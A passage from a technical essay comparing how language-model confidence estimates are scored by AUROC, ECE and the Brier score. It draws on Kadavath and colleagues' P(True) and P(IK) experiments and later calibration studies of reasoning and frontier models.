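The six-answer example from the previous section shows the effect. The correct answers had probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and the wrong ones had 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.78. Isotonic regression gives the answers at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 the same probability, 0.33, which turns the two wrongly ordered pairs into ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC rises to 0.89.

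In the 2023 paper, Berta and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Isotonic regression can raise AUROC on the data used to fit it, but can't lower it. The method replaces the ROC curve with its convex hull, which bridges any dents in the curve with straight lines.

On new answers AUROC can fall, because the order within a merged group may have been informative. Each correctly ordered pair that becomes a tie loses half a point. Menon and colleagues suggest breaking ties with the original scores, which restores the original AUROC. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, treat isotonic regression as if it always preserved the order, but it does so only with such a tie-break. They do warn against histogram binning, which sorts predictions into a few fixed bins and gives every prediction in a bin the same value.

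Temperature scaling can change the order of answers when a model chooses among three or more options and its confidence is the probability of the chosen one. The temperature then acts on the scores of all the options before the model converts them to probabilities. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four options:

| Image | Probabilities of the four options | Top option at T = 1 | Top option at T = 0.3 |
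|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

Image A has the higher confidence at first, but it also has a strong second option at 0.40. Image B's top option is twice as probable as each of the others. A low temperature exaggerates the ratios between options, which raises B's confidence much more than A's and reverses their order. With only two options, the order can't reverse because the confidence depends on a single ratio. Temperature can therefore change the order when confidence is the probability of the chosen letter in a four-option exam, but not when it is P(True), which has two options.

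Studies disagree about whether this reordering helps. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually raised AUROC, often by a lot. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), the average AUROC of a group of neural classifiers fell from 0.841 to 0.789 with a temperature of about 15. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* found that temperature scaling hardly helped detect wrong predictions. The effect evidently depends on the classifier and the size of the correction, so it makes sense to measure AUROC again after rescaling a multiple-choice confidence.

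### Is calibration cheap to repair?

If a single number can fix an evaluator's calibration, it seems sensible to choose the evaluator with the best AUROC and recalibrate it later. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can repair reliability but not resolution, which supports this view. Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, also support it. Temperature scaling, which fits one number, greatly improved ECE but hardly changed how well the classifiers could identify and set aside their own mistakes. Averaging five networks helped much more with this because it added information about which predictions were doubtful, but it required training each network separately.

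However, recalibration needs labelled answers from the conditions in which people will use the evaluator. In their 2023 paper, Berta and colleagues state the assumption that the examples used for recalibration and the later examples come from the same distribution. In the base-rate example, the two-level evaluator was already perfectly calibrated on the original questions, so more recalibration on those questions would not have prevented its errors on the harder ones.

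When only the base rate has changed, correcting the probabilities takes fairly little data. With 100 labelled answers to the new questions, one could estimate a 10% base rate with a standard error of three percentage points and shift all the probabilities accordingly. But a new task may also change which answers the evaluator rates highly, and then each region of the probability scale may need its own correction. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject has no single set of conditions from which to sample labelled answers. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) head, for instance, was poorly calibrated on kinds of questions it had not seen in training.

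A change of conditions can also make the ranking worse. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly distorted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital that hadn't supplied the training data. As the distortions grew, accuracy on the classifiers' most confident predictions fell further below the ideal. A change in the base rate alone doesn't affect AUROC, but changes like these can, so a good AUROC on old data doesn't guarantee a good one on new data either.

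An operator who chooses an evaluator by AUROC still needs labels to find a cut-off above which answers are probably right, because a ranking doesn't show where to stop accepting them. Flores and colleagues cite a theoretical result that choosing the best cut-off amounts to recalibrating the evaluator. The overconfident ranker is perfect with a cut-off of 0.95 and useless with one of 0.5, but its AUROC of 1 doesn't show which to use.

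Ma and colleagues argue that correcting confidence after training is not enough for reasoning models. They trained a separate classifier to predict, from statistics about the generated tokens, whether their model's answers were correct. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the classifier's ECE was 0.363, hardly better than the 0.370 of the model's own token probabilities, and its AUROC was worse, 0.642 against 0.736. But the classifier replaced the model's confidence with a new prediction, so its failure is weak evidence about whether adjusting the original confidence with a temperature or a shift would have worked.

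With enough labelled answers from the right conditions, one can test directly whether recalibration works by fitting it for each candidate evaluator on some of the answers and calculating the Brier score on the rest. The scores reflect both the discrimination that AUROC is meant to capture and any miscalibration that remains. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues similarly recommend choosing when to stop training by the loss after temperature scaling.

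In their experiments on image data, this gave a lower final log loss than stopping at the lowest raw loss and then applying the same scaling. It also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results on small datasets were noisy. Users without suitable labels have to use the probabilities without adjusting them, so the raw Brier score on the most similar test set available is a better guide than AUROC.

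## What the 2022 Anthropic experiments found

Kadavath and colleagues tested four language models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models had learned only to predict text, about 10% of which was code. Only one short experiment used models that had been trained further as assistants.

The experimenters measured P(True) on five tasks: answering trivia questions (TriviaQA), supplying the missing last word of a passage (Lambada), doing arithmetic such as 423 times 740, solving school mathematics problems with written working (GSM8k), and writing Python functions that must pass a set of tests (HumanEval).

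### More examples mainly improved calibration

Kadavath and colleagues asked for P(True) in three ways. The simplest used a fixed prompt with six worked examples, each with a question, a proposed answer and the correct verdict. They call this "zero-shot" because the prompt was the same for every task and contained no examples from the task. The second also showed the model five of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them. The third kept these comparison answers but replaced the six fixed examples with 20 drawn at random from the task.

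With the fixed prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones, but the probabilities were badly calibrated. Most were near 0.5. On arithmetic, nearly all were above 0.5 for both right and wrong answers, so accepting every answer above 0.5 would have meant accepting almost all of them. The overconfident ranker is a more extreme example of the same fault.

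Using more examples from the task mainly improved calibration and had much less effect on AUROC. The version with 20 examples and comparison answers had the best Brier score on every task.

One possible explanation is that the examples show the model the base rate, meaning how often its answers to this kind of question are right. In the fixed prompt, three of the six proposed answers are correct, which suggests a base rate of one half whatever the task. Twenty random examples give a better estimate. The model could then raise or lower all its probabilities together, which would improve calibration without changing their order. The experiments don't separate this effect from other things the model might learn from the examples.

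The comparison answers show the model how far its attempts at a question agree. If it names Thomas Jefferson in two of five attempts and James Monroe in one, the disagreement is a reason to doubt Monroe. Seeing these attempts improved self-evaluation considerably on trivia, Lambada and arithmetic, but less on programs and GSM8k, where the answers are long.

Kadavath and colleagues also found that answers with P(True) above 0.5 were well above the full set of answers in accuracy, and that the gap grew with model size. On HumanEval and GSM8k, however, the fixed prompt seemed to do better on this measure than the 20 examples, which gave the better Brier score. The accuracy measure depends only on which answers fall above the cut-off, while the Brier score also depends on how far each probability is from the outcome.

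### Small models that always expect to fail

On arithmetic, GSM8k and HumanEval, the Brier score did not steadily improve with model size. Kadavath and colleagues explain that the smaller models fail nearly every problem, so they can get a good Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near 0. The small models' good calibration on these tasks is uninformative for the same reason.

For a fairer comparison, the experimenters had several models judge the same answers, and larger models had higher AUROCs. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge for evaluators of every size. Larger models were still better at judging their own answers than smaller models were at judging theirs, even though the larger models' answers were harder to judge.

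Models also seem to be worse at judging their own answers than answers written by others. In the balanced test with answer options from existing exams, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own mistakes are harder for it to catch because they tend to look plausible to it.

### One temperature for a model trained on human feedback

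In the short experiment with assistants, Kadavath and colleagues tested models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The models' probabilities looked very badly calibrated. The researchers expected this, because such training concentrates a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86.

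Kadavath and colleagues used one temperature for all three evaluations, which is encouraging because it suggests that training had made the models overconfident in a fairly uniform way. But they warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

Later results are less consistent. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested four models trained on human preferences, which they chose for their poor calibration. On multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling reduced the models' ECEs from 0.14–0.20 to 0.06–0.11. On a dataset outside the calibration data, one model's ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.022, but another's fell only from 0.133 to 0.116.

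### The P(IK) scores

For P(IK), the experimenters added a new output head to the 52-billion-parameter model and trained the two together. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions. The Python problems came from public code on GitHub because HumanEval is small. Neither version was trained on GSM8k.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
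|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The two heads can be compared within a row because both predict outcomes for the same questions. Training on four tasks improved both measures in every row, including GSM8k.

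On arithmetic, the head trained only on trivia already had an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. Much of that score must come from miscalibration, whatever the base rate was. As shown earlier, the AUROC of a calibrated evaluator determines the average gap between two of its probabilities. For a given average gap, the variance is smallest when the probabilities are evenly spread, which gives

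Brier skill score ≥ 3π(1 − π)(2·AUROC − 1)²

A calibrated evaluator with an AUROC of 0.928 has a Brier score no worse than 0.114, whatever the base rate. Perfect recalibration would therefore have improved the head's Brier score by at least 0.08, which is more than half of the 0.152 improvement that came from training on all four tasks.

Lambada shows how a head can score much worse than 0.25. Kadavath and colleagues report that the head trained on trivia gave uniformly low probabilities there, and that these were systematically too low. For illustration, if 65% of the questions counted as known and the head said 0.2 every time, its score would be

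0.65 × 0.8² + 0.35 × 0.2² = 0.43

A head that always output 0.5 would have a much better Brier score, although its AUROC would be 0.5 instead of 0.606. Training on four tasks corrected the low probabilities and also raised AUROC to 0.853.

The same failure occurs in newer models. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success rate from its internal activity. They trained one on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answers correctly about 4% of the time. On GSM8k, where the same model is right 96% of the time, this classifier had a Brier score of 0.85, apparently because it had learned to predict that the model would usually be wrong.

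Comparisons between rows are less reliable. After training on trivia, the head had a much better AUROC on arithmetic than on Python, 0.928 against 0.687, but a worse Brier score, 0.194 against 0.164. The two tasks can have different base rates, so these scores don't establish a trade-off between discrimination and calibration. If the model answered 20% of the Python problems correctly, a head that always output 0.2 would score 0.16, slightly better than the trained head. If it answered half of them correctly, the best constant score would be 0.25, and the trained head's 0.164 would be a clear improvement. The bound shows that the arithmetic probabilities were miscalibrated, but we can't tell from the table whether the Python probabilities were better calibrated.

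Kadavath and colleagues call the GSM8k Brier scores somewhat misleading, because the model fails most of the questions and the head gives those questions a low P(IK). Few questions had a success rate above one half, so the experimenters used a cut-off of one quarter in some graphs, though not for the scores in the table. Training on four tasks improved calibration on GSM8k, but the head went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

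An appendix also tests signals that aren't probabilities of being correct, such as how much a model's answers vary across 200 attempts at the same question. AUROC can be computed directly from such a signal, but the Brier score requires converting it to a probability first. On HumanEval, variation was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct, and it was worse for larger models because they often wrote many different programs that all worked.

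### Self-knowledge or the difficulty of the question

The experimenters tested whether P(IK) reflects more than a question's general difficulty. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. To predict each model's success on trivia, they trained one head starting from A and another starting from B.

| Head starts from | Predicting A's success: AUROC | Brier score | Predicting B's success: AUROC | Brier score |
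|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.863 | 0.149 | 0.846 | 0.158 |
| Model B | 0.863 | 0.150 | 0.872 | 0.144 |

If P(IK) relied heavily on self-knowledge, each model should be the better starting point for predicting its own success. This was true for model B, but the two starting points predicted model A's success equally well. In another test, each model's average P(IK) was about 0.06 higher on questions only it got right than on questions only the other model got right. Kadavath and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed but encouraging.

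*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested the same idea with larger models from the Qwen and Llama families and found that each predicted the other's correctness about as well as its own. Good P(IK) scores may therefore come mostly from recognizing which questions are difficult.

P(IK) changes with the information in the model's context. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, although the head that predicts P(IK) was trained only on questions without added context. Hints for GSM8k problems also raised P(IK), and correct hints raised it more than incorrect ones.

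### Scoring a success rate as a yes or no

The definitions in the paper's appendix imply another problem with the P(IK) Brier scores. The head learns to predict a success rate over 30 answers, but the experimenters score it against that rate rounded to 1 or 0. The table shows the penalties two estimates would receive under three ways of scoring, for a question that the model gets right 60% of the time.

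| What the estimate is compared with | Estimate of 0.6 | Estimate of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One random answer, right or wrong (on average) | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| The success rate itself | 0 | 0.16 |
| The success rate rounded to 1 | 0.16 | 0 |

Reporting the true success rate gives the best Brier score under the first two methods but not under the third. The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule under the third method, but for the probability that the model gets the question right more than half of the time. A head that could estimate the success rate exactly would therefore score best by outputting 1 or 0 instead of that rate.

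How much the rounding matters depends on how many questions have middling success rates. If the rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a head that predicted every rate exactly would still score 0.083. If the rates were all close to 0 or 1, rounding would change little. The score of 0.042 on arithmetic suggests that this was roughly the case there.

Rounding does not lower the AUROC of such a perfect head, because the head still ranks every question above one half ahead of every question below one half. Its AUROC would be 1 and its Brier score would be 0.083, so the labels can cause part of an apparent gap between discrimination and calibration.

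The labels are also noisy near the cut-off. If a model's true success rate on a question is 0.6, there is an 18% chance that 15 or fewer of its 30 answers are correct and the question is labelled unknown. More answers per question would reduce this noise but not the error caused by rounding. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, simulated a forecaster that stated every probability exactly, then scored it against rounded outcomes. The forecaster's ECE was 0.115 with 500 cases and with 10,000.

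Recalibrating P(IK) on rounded labels could make it a worse estimate of the success rate. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem, in which people disagree about the right label and researchers keep only the majority's choice. In a simulated example, temperature scaling on the majority labels reduced the ECE against those labels from 0.033 to 0.011, but raised it from 0.063 to 0.096 against labels drawn from the full range of opinions, because it pushed the probabilities too close to 1.

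Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) saw a related effect in language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, took the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence, and graded only that answer. When models without assistant training reasoned step by step on GSM8k, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples, so the models looked underconfident.

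The simplest remedy is to leave the success rate unrounded, as Yang and colleagues do. Their Brier score is the average of (q − f)², where f is a question's success rate, so a head that predicts every rate exactly scores 0. The ordinary score on single answers is higher, on average, by the mean of f(1 − f), matching the p(1 − p) term in the earlier formula for the expected score. Because f is an estimate, sampling error adds to the score, but by at most about 0.008 with 30 answers per question. Kadavath and colleagues had 30 graded answers to each question, so they could have calculated this score.

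## What measurements on newer models show

Kadavath and colleagues mostly tested models trained only to predict text. Newer reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, and an evaluator can judge this reasoning as well as the answer. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* compares more than ten kinds of evaluator on 347,496 answers from six such models. All six have downloadable weights and range from about 4 to 33 billion parameters.

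### A benchmark of reasoning models

The researchers trained evaluators for each model on about 55,000 answers to questions from ten public datasets. They tested the evaluators on about 292,000 answers from six other datasets, which cover mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. They checked multiple-choice answers against the key and had a language model, GPT-5-nano, grade the rest.

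The table shows five of the evaluators. The scores are averages over the six test datasets and then over the six models.

| Evaluator | How it works | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTIN | A small text classifier reads the question and the reasoning | 0.672 | 0.160 | 0.217 |
| ETTIN-HGA | The same, but it also judges each step of the reasoning | 0.670 | 0.148 | 0.211 |
| Chain graph (GNN-SB-GCN) | A network links the model's internal state at each step to the next step | 0.653 | 0.150 | 0.216 |
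| Dense graph (GNN-SR-Transformer) | The same, but each step is linked to all later steps | 0.656 | 0.175 | 0.208 |
| Stated confidence | The model picks one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain" | 0.603 | 0.279 | 0.307 |

The models' stated confidence has a Brier score of 0.307, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every answer a probability of 0.5. The four trained evaluators all score below 0.25, but that is a weak test because the models' accuracy varied so much between datasets. Always stating a model's actual success rate on each test dataset would have scored about 0.178 on average, better than any of the evaluators.

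Knowing those rates requires labelled answers from the test datasets, so a fairer baseline is the success rate on the training data. Predicting that rate for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.27. The trained evaluators did much better, so some of what they learned carried over to new kinds of questions. But the models were right on 60% to 83% of the training questions and only 37% to 70% of the test questions, so an evaluator that had learned to expect the higher rates would be overconfident on the test.

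One test dataset may also have had faulty labels. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, all six models were right only 23% to 29% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet Qwen3-14B had correctly answered 83% of the medical exam questions in the training data. Nearly all the evaluators' calibration curves on MedMCQA were flat: answers they gave high probabilities were right about as often as answers they gave low ones. A wrong answer key would produce this pattern, although the questions may instead have been much harder than those in the training data.

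### Tuning for AUROC and calibration together

In preliminary experiments, the researchers chose the evaluators' settings by AUROC alone and often got very poor calibration. They then switched to a composite score:

composite = 0.6 · AUROC + 0.4 · (1 − ECE)

They gave AUROC a weight of 0.6 to favor ranking slightly. Under this formula, lowering the ECE by 0.01 has the same effect as raising AUROC by about 0.007.

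In the ten-answer example, the composite is 0.88 for the two-level evaluator, 0.82 for the overconfident ranker and 0.70 for the constant evaluator. The two-level evaluator also has the best Brier score, but the constant evaluator's Brier score is better than the ranker's. The ranker does better on the composite because its perfect AUROC adds 0.3 more than the constant evaluator's AUROC does, while its ECE of 0.455 lowers its composite by only 0.18.

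An evaluator that always states the correct base rate gets a composite of 0.70 on any test set. In the benchmark, ETTIN-HGA's average scores give 0.74 and the models' stated confidence gives 0.65, so such an evaluator would beat the stated confidence and come fairly close to ETTIN-HGA, the best evaluator. To guard against this, the researchers also required an evaluator to recognise at least half of the right answers and at least half of the wrong ones at its best cut-off, which a constant evaluator can't do.

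The composite also has the faults of ECE, which depends on how the answers are binned and isn't a proper score. The Brier score would have been simpler because it has no weight to choose. The dense graph has the best Brier score but ranks sixth by the composite among the ten evaluators in the paper's main table.

The paper doesn't describe recalibrating the finished evaluators as part of its training methods. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the obvious alternative of choosing the settings with the best AUROC and then correcting the probabilities using labelled answers.

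### The evidence for a trade-off

The paper's main conclusion is that discrimination and calibration show a "persistent trade-off", because the evaluator with the best AUROC, ETTIN, doesn't have the best ECE. The table gives little support for this. ETTIN-HGA has the best ECE, and its AUROC is only 0.002 below ETTIN's, so an operator who chose it for its calibration would lose almost no ranking ability.

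Across the ten evaluators in the main table, those that rank answers better (higher AUROC) also tend to be better calibrated (lower ECE). The rank correlation between the two is about 0.8, where 1 would mean the evaluators fall in the same order from best to worst on both measures. The two evaluators with the worst AUROC also have the worst ECE.

The differences between the leading evaluators are small compared with how much each one varies across the six language models. The standard deviation of AUROC is 0.04 for ETTIN and 0.03 for ETTIN-HGA. These figures aren't margins of error for the difference between the two, since both evaluators may do well or badly on the same models. Averages can't show whether one evaluator is consistently ahead, so that would require comparing them model by model.

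Which method is better calibrated also depends on how the results are averaged. In the main table, ETTIN-HGA has a lower average ECE than the dense graph, 0.148 against 0.175. When the researchers combined the six models' results on each dataset, the dense graph's average was slightly lower, 0.089 against 0.091. Combining the models probably lowers the error because overconfidence about one model's answers cancels underconfidence about another's.

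The preliminary experiments are better evidence of a conflict between AUROC and calibration, because tuning for AUROC alone damaged calibration. But they don't show that an evaluator good at one must be worse at the other.

### How an evaluator can win only on the Brier score

The dense graph has the best Brier score, 0.208, although it ranks fourth on AUROC and seventh on ECE. ETTIN-HGA does better on both of those measures but has a slightly worse Brier score, 0.211. This can happen because the Brier score combines discrimination and calibration but measures them differently from AUROC and ECE.

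An evaluator can have a better Brier score than another despite a worse AUROC and ECE, as two evaluators from earlier illustrate. The evenly spread evaluator is perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.167. Suppose the two-level evaluator is always 0.05 too high, so it gives 0.85 and 0.25 to groups that are 80% and 20% correct. Its AUROC of 0.80 and ECE of 0.05 are both worse, but its Brier score of 0.16 + 0.05² = 0.1625 is better because the Brier score gives more weight to the large difference between its two groups.

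The size of the calibration errors also affects the Brier score, which squares them and so gives large errors more weight than ECE does. If an evaluator is off by 0.15 on every answer, its ECE is 0.15 and the errors add 0.0225 to its Brier score. If another is off by 0.5 on a quarter of the answers and exactly right on the rest, its ECE is only 0.125, but the errors add 0.0625.

Something like this may have happened in the benchmark. On average, ETTIN-HGA classified only 28% of the wrong answers as wrong, while the dense graph classified 43% correctly. Wrong answers that get high probabilities produce the largest squared errors. However, the Brier scores differ by only 0.003, which may be too little to need an explanation.

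The same pattern appears in a study of older models. In *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation*, Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B label features of conversations, such as whether the user completed a task, and estimate their confidence in each label. Prompting the model to debate its own decision gave an AUROC of 0.692, an ECE of 0.078 and a Brier score of 0.104. Using the agreement among several answers as the confidence gave a worse AUROC (0.672) and ECE (0.086) but a better Brier score (0.095).

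Bodhwani and colleagues also found a clear conflict between ranking and calibration. They asked the model for the probability of each possible label, and then asked it to reflect on its reasoning before giving those probabilities.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability for every label | 0.591 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| With reflection | 0.697 | 0.301 | 0.256 |
| With reflection and an adjustment | 0.740 | 0.175 | 0.125 |

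Reflection greatly improved the ranking but nearly doubled the Brier score. The adjustment then reduced the calibration error and also improved the ranking. It could change the ranking because it uses the probabilities of all the labels, with more weight on labels close to the chosen one. On a five-point scale, for example, it counts doubt between 4 and 5 as less serious than doubt between 1 and 5.

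### Probes and stated confidence

A model's internal activity may contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests this with probes, small classifiers trained on that activity. The paper's main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads news articles and gives short answers to questions about future events, such as where a court hearing will take place. It also states the probability that each answer is correct.

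The test used ten answers to each of 302 questions, and about 37% of the answers were correct. The probe and the model's stated confidence ranked the answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. The model was especially overconfident at the top of the scale, where answers it rated about 0.93 were right 70% of the time and answers it rated about 0.75 were right only 44%.

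The stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.190, better than the 0.233 from always saying 37%. Sarfati and colleagues show the probes' Brier scores only as a heat map. Shifting all the probabilities in a bin by the gap between the bin's average confidence and its accuracy lowers the Brier score by the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the ECE. The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, so correcting it on the same answers would lower its Brier score by at least 0.093² = 0.009, to 0.181 or lower. The reduction would be larger if a few bins have most of the error.

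Sarfati and colleagues also compared many probe designs. One ranked answers well but was persistently overconfident, while another ranked them about as well and was far better calibrated. AUROC alone would have given no strong reason to prefer the second. They considered the Brier score a more reliable summary of calibration across designs than ECE, because a probe that is close to guessing can have a low ECE.

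They repeated the comparison on two larger models, with 2,960 answers from each.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Here the probes did better on both measures. But GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in the reasoning that the probe used. On the 423 usable answers without such a draft, the probe's advantage in AUROC was small enough that it could be due to chance.

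The result on 580 answers to mathematics competition problems depended on the model. For Qwen3-8B without further training, the probe beat the alternatives on both AUROC and ECE. For a version trained to give calibrated confidence, the probe had the best AUROC, 0.929, but the model's stated confidence, after isotonic recalibration, had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe was not recalibrated, which may explain part of that difference.

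### Asking for a whole distribution

A model that states confidence in only one answer may neglect the alternatives. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models to list all plausible answers and give them probabilities that add up to 1. For questions without fixed options, the list included "None of the above". The researchers compared this method with asking for a single answer and its probability, and with asking for two guesses and a probability for each.

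These are GPT-4.1's results on three sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 0.648 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Two guesses | 71.3% | 0.734 | 0.178 | 0.197 |
| Whole distribution | 71.4% | 0.760 | 0.136 | 0.163 |

Asking for the whole distribution gave the best results on all three measures. The same was true for DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models, and for all four models on open-ended questions. Each prompt produced its own answers, so the confidence estimates being compared weren't for identical answers. But GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed between prompts, so a change in accuracy can't explain the drop in its Brier score from 0.263 to 0.163.

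With the one-answer prompt, GPT-4.1 scored only slightly better than the 0.280 it would have got by claiming certainty every time. Stating 71% for every answer would have scored about 0.20. The two-guess prompt hardly improved on that 0.20, but asking for the whole distribution clearly did.

The measures no longer gave the same winner when Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method. The next table shows GPT-4.1's results on open-ended questions, where its accuracy was between 65% and 67%.

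| Version of the distribution prompt | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.718 | 0.100 | 0.210 |
| Probabilities need not add up to 1 | 0.733 | 0.175 | 0.233 |
| The same, rescaled afterwards to add up to 1 | 0.674 | 0.125 | 0.223 |

Dropping the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 gave the best AUROC but the worst ECE and Brier score.

On open-ended questions, rescaling the probabilities afterwards improved calibration but lowered AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674. On multiple-choice questions, it raised AUROC from 0.680 to 0.750. The rescaling divides each answer's probability by the total for that question. Because the total differs between questions, this can change how answers rank across questions, which can raise or lower AUROC. The Brier score improved in both cases, from 0.233 to 0.223 on open-ended questions and from 0.236 to 0.159 on multiple-choice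 ones.

### Frontier models on the same court cases

Models are easier to compare when they all predict the same events. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tested how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 predict court rulings, rather than how well they judge their own answers. Each model received the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and estimated the probability that the court had found a violation, which it had in exactly half of them.

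Saka also tested a "fusion" pipeline, a design that people working on legal AI have repeatedly proposed. The model gives each paragraph of facts its own probability, and several formulas then combine these probabilities into one.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one probability per case | 0.851 | 0.205 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one probability per case | 0.830 | 0.158 | 0.197 |
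| GPT-5.5 with the pipeline | 0.783 | 0.463 | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with the pipeline | 0.816 | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Without the pipeline, GPT-5.5 has the better AUROC and Claude Opus 4.8 has the better ECE and Brier score. The 95% intervals for AUROC are 0.80 to 0.90 for GPT-5.5 and 0.77 to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.8. They overlap widely, so 200 cases aren't enough to establish which model ranks the cases better.

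The pipeline made all three measures worse for both models. The fall in AUROC could be due to chance, since those intervals overlap too, but the Brier score more than doubled. Saka traces the problem to the base rate of violations in the training cases, which was 89.8%. The pipeline starts from that rate and counts a paragraph as evidence for a violation only if the paragraph's own probability is above 0.898.

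In one case where the court did find a violation, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the nine paragraphs probabilities between 0.56 and 0.97, with an average of 0.79. One of the pipeline's formulas combined them into 0.12 because it counted every probability below 0.898 as evidence against a violation. Saka writes that the high base rate pulled the probabilities towards the more common outcome, but in this example it pushed them the other way.

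Simply averaging the paragraphs' probabilities avoided the problem. For GPT-5.5, it lowered the ECE from 0.205 to 0.125 but did not improve the Brier score, which went from 0.207 to 0.212. With only 200 cases, that difference of 0.005 could easily be due to chance.

Another of Saka's tests used no language model and covered 1,000 cases, 89.8% of which had violations. A classifier based on word frequencies rated each paragraph, and different formulas combined the ratings into a forecast for each case. One formula had an AUROC of only 0.541 but a Brier score of 0.150. Two others ranked the cases far better, with AUROCs of about 0.82, but had worse Brier scores of 0.198 and 0.222. Always predicting an 89.8% chance of a violation would have scored 0.092, better than all three, so even the best Brier score among them did not indicate a useful forecast.

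### The same score from a small and a large model

In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) measured the confidence of nine models on 2,364 medical exam questions. They asked each model each question ten times and converted the spread of its answers into a confidence between 0 and 1. This confidence doesn't directly estimate the chance of being right. For example, a model that chose one option seven times and another three times would have a confidence of 0.56, not 0.7.

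With four options to choose from, GPT-5.1 was right 89.2% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.07, better than the 0.096 it would have scored by always stating 89.2% confidence. Testoni and Calixto then removed the options from some of the questions and had models answer in their own words. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell to 69.3% and its Brier score rose to 0.24, worse than the 0.213 it would have scored by always stating 69.3% confidence.

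Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, also had a Brier score of 0.24 on the multiple-choice questions. It answered 55.6% of them correctly, so stating 55.6% confidence every time would have scored 0.247. Although the two models had the same Brier score, Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better than this baseline, while GPT-5.1 did worse than its own.

GPT-5.1 was overconfident on the open-ended questions, with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 69%. That gap adds about 0.21² = 0.044 to its Brier score. Without it, the score would be about 0.20, a little better than always predicting the base rate. Agreement among repeated answers is a poor guide to accuracy when a model makes the same mistake every time.

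Testoni and Calixto mainly wanted to see whether irrelevant personal details affect a model's reliability. In one test, they added a sentence saying that the patient identifies as homosexual. On the multiple-choice questions, this lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 1.35 percentage points and raised its Brier score by 6%. For OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and the Brier score rose by 32%.

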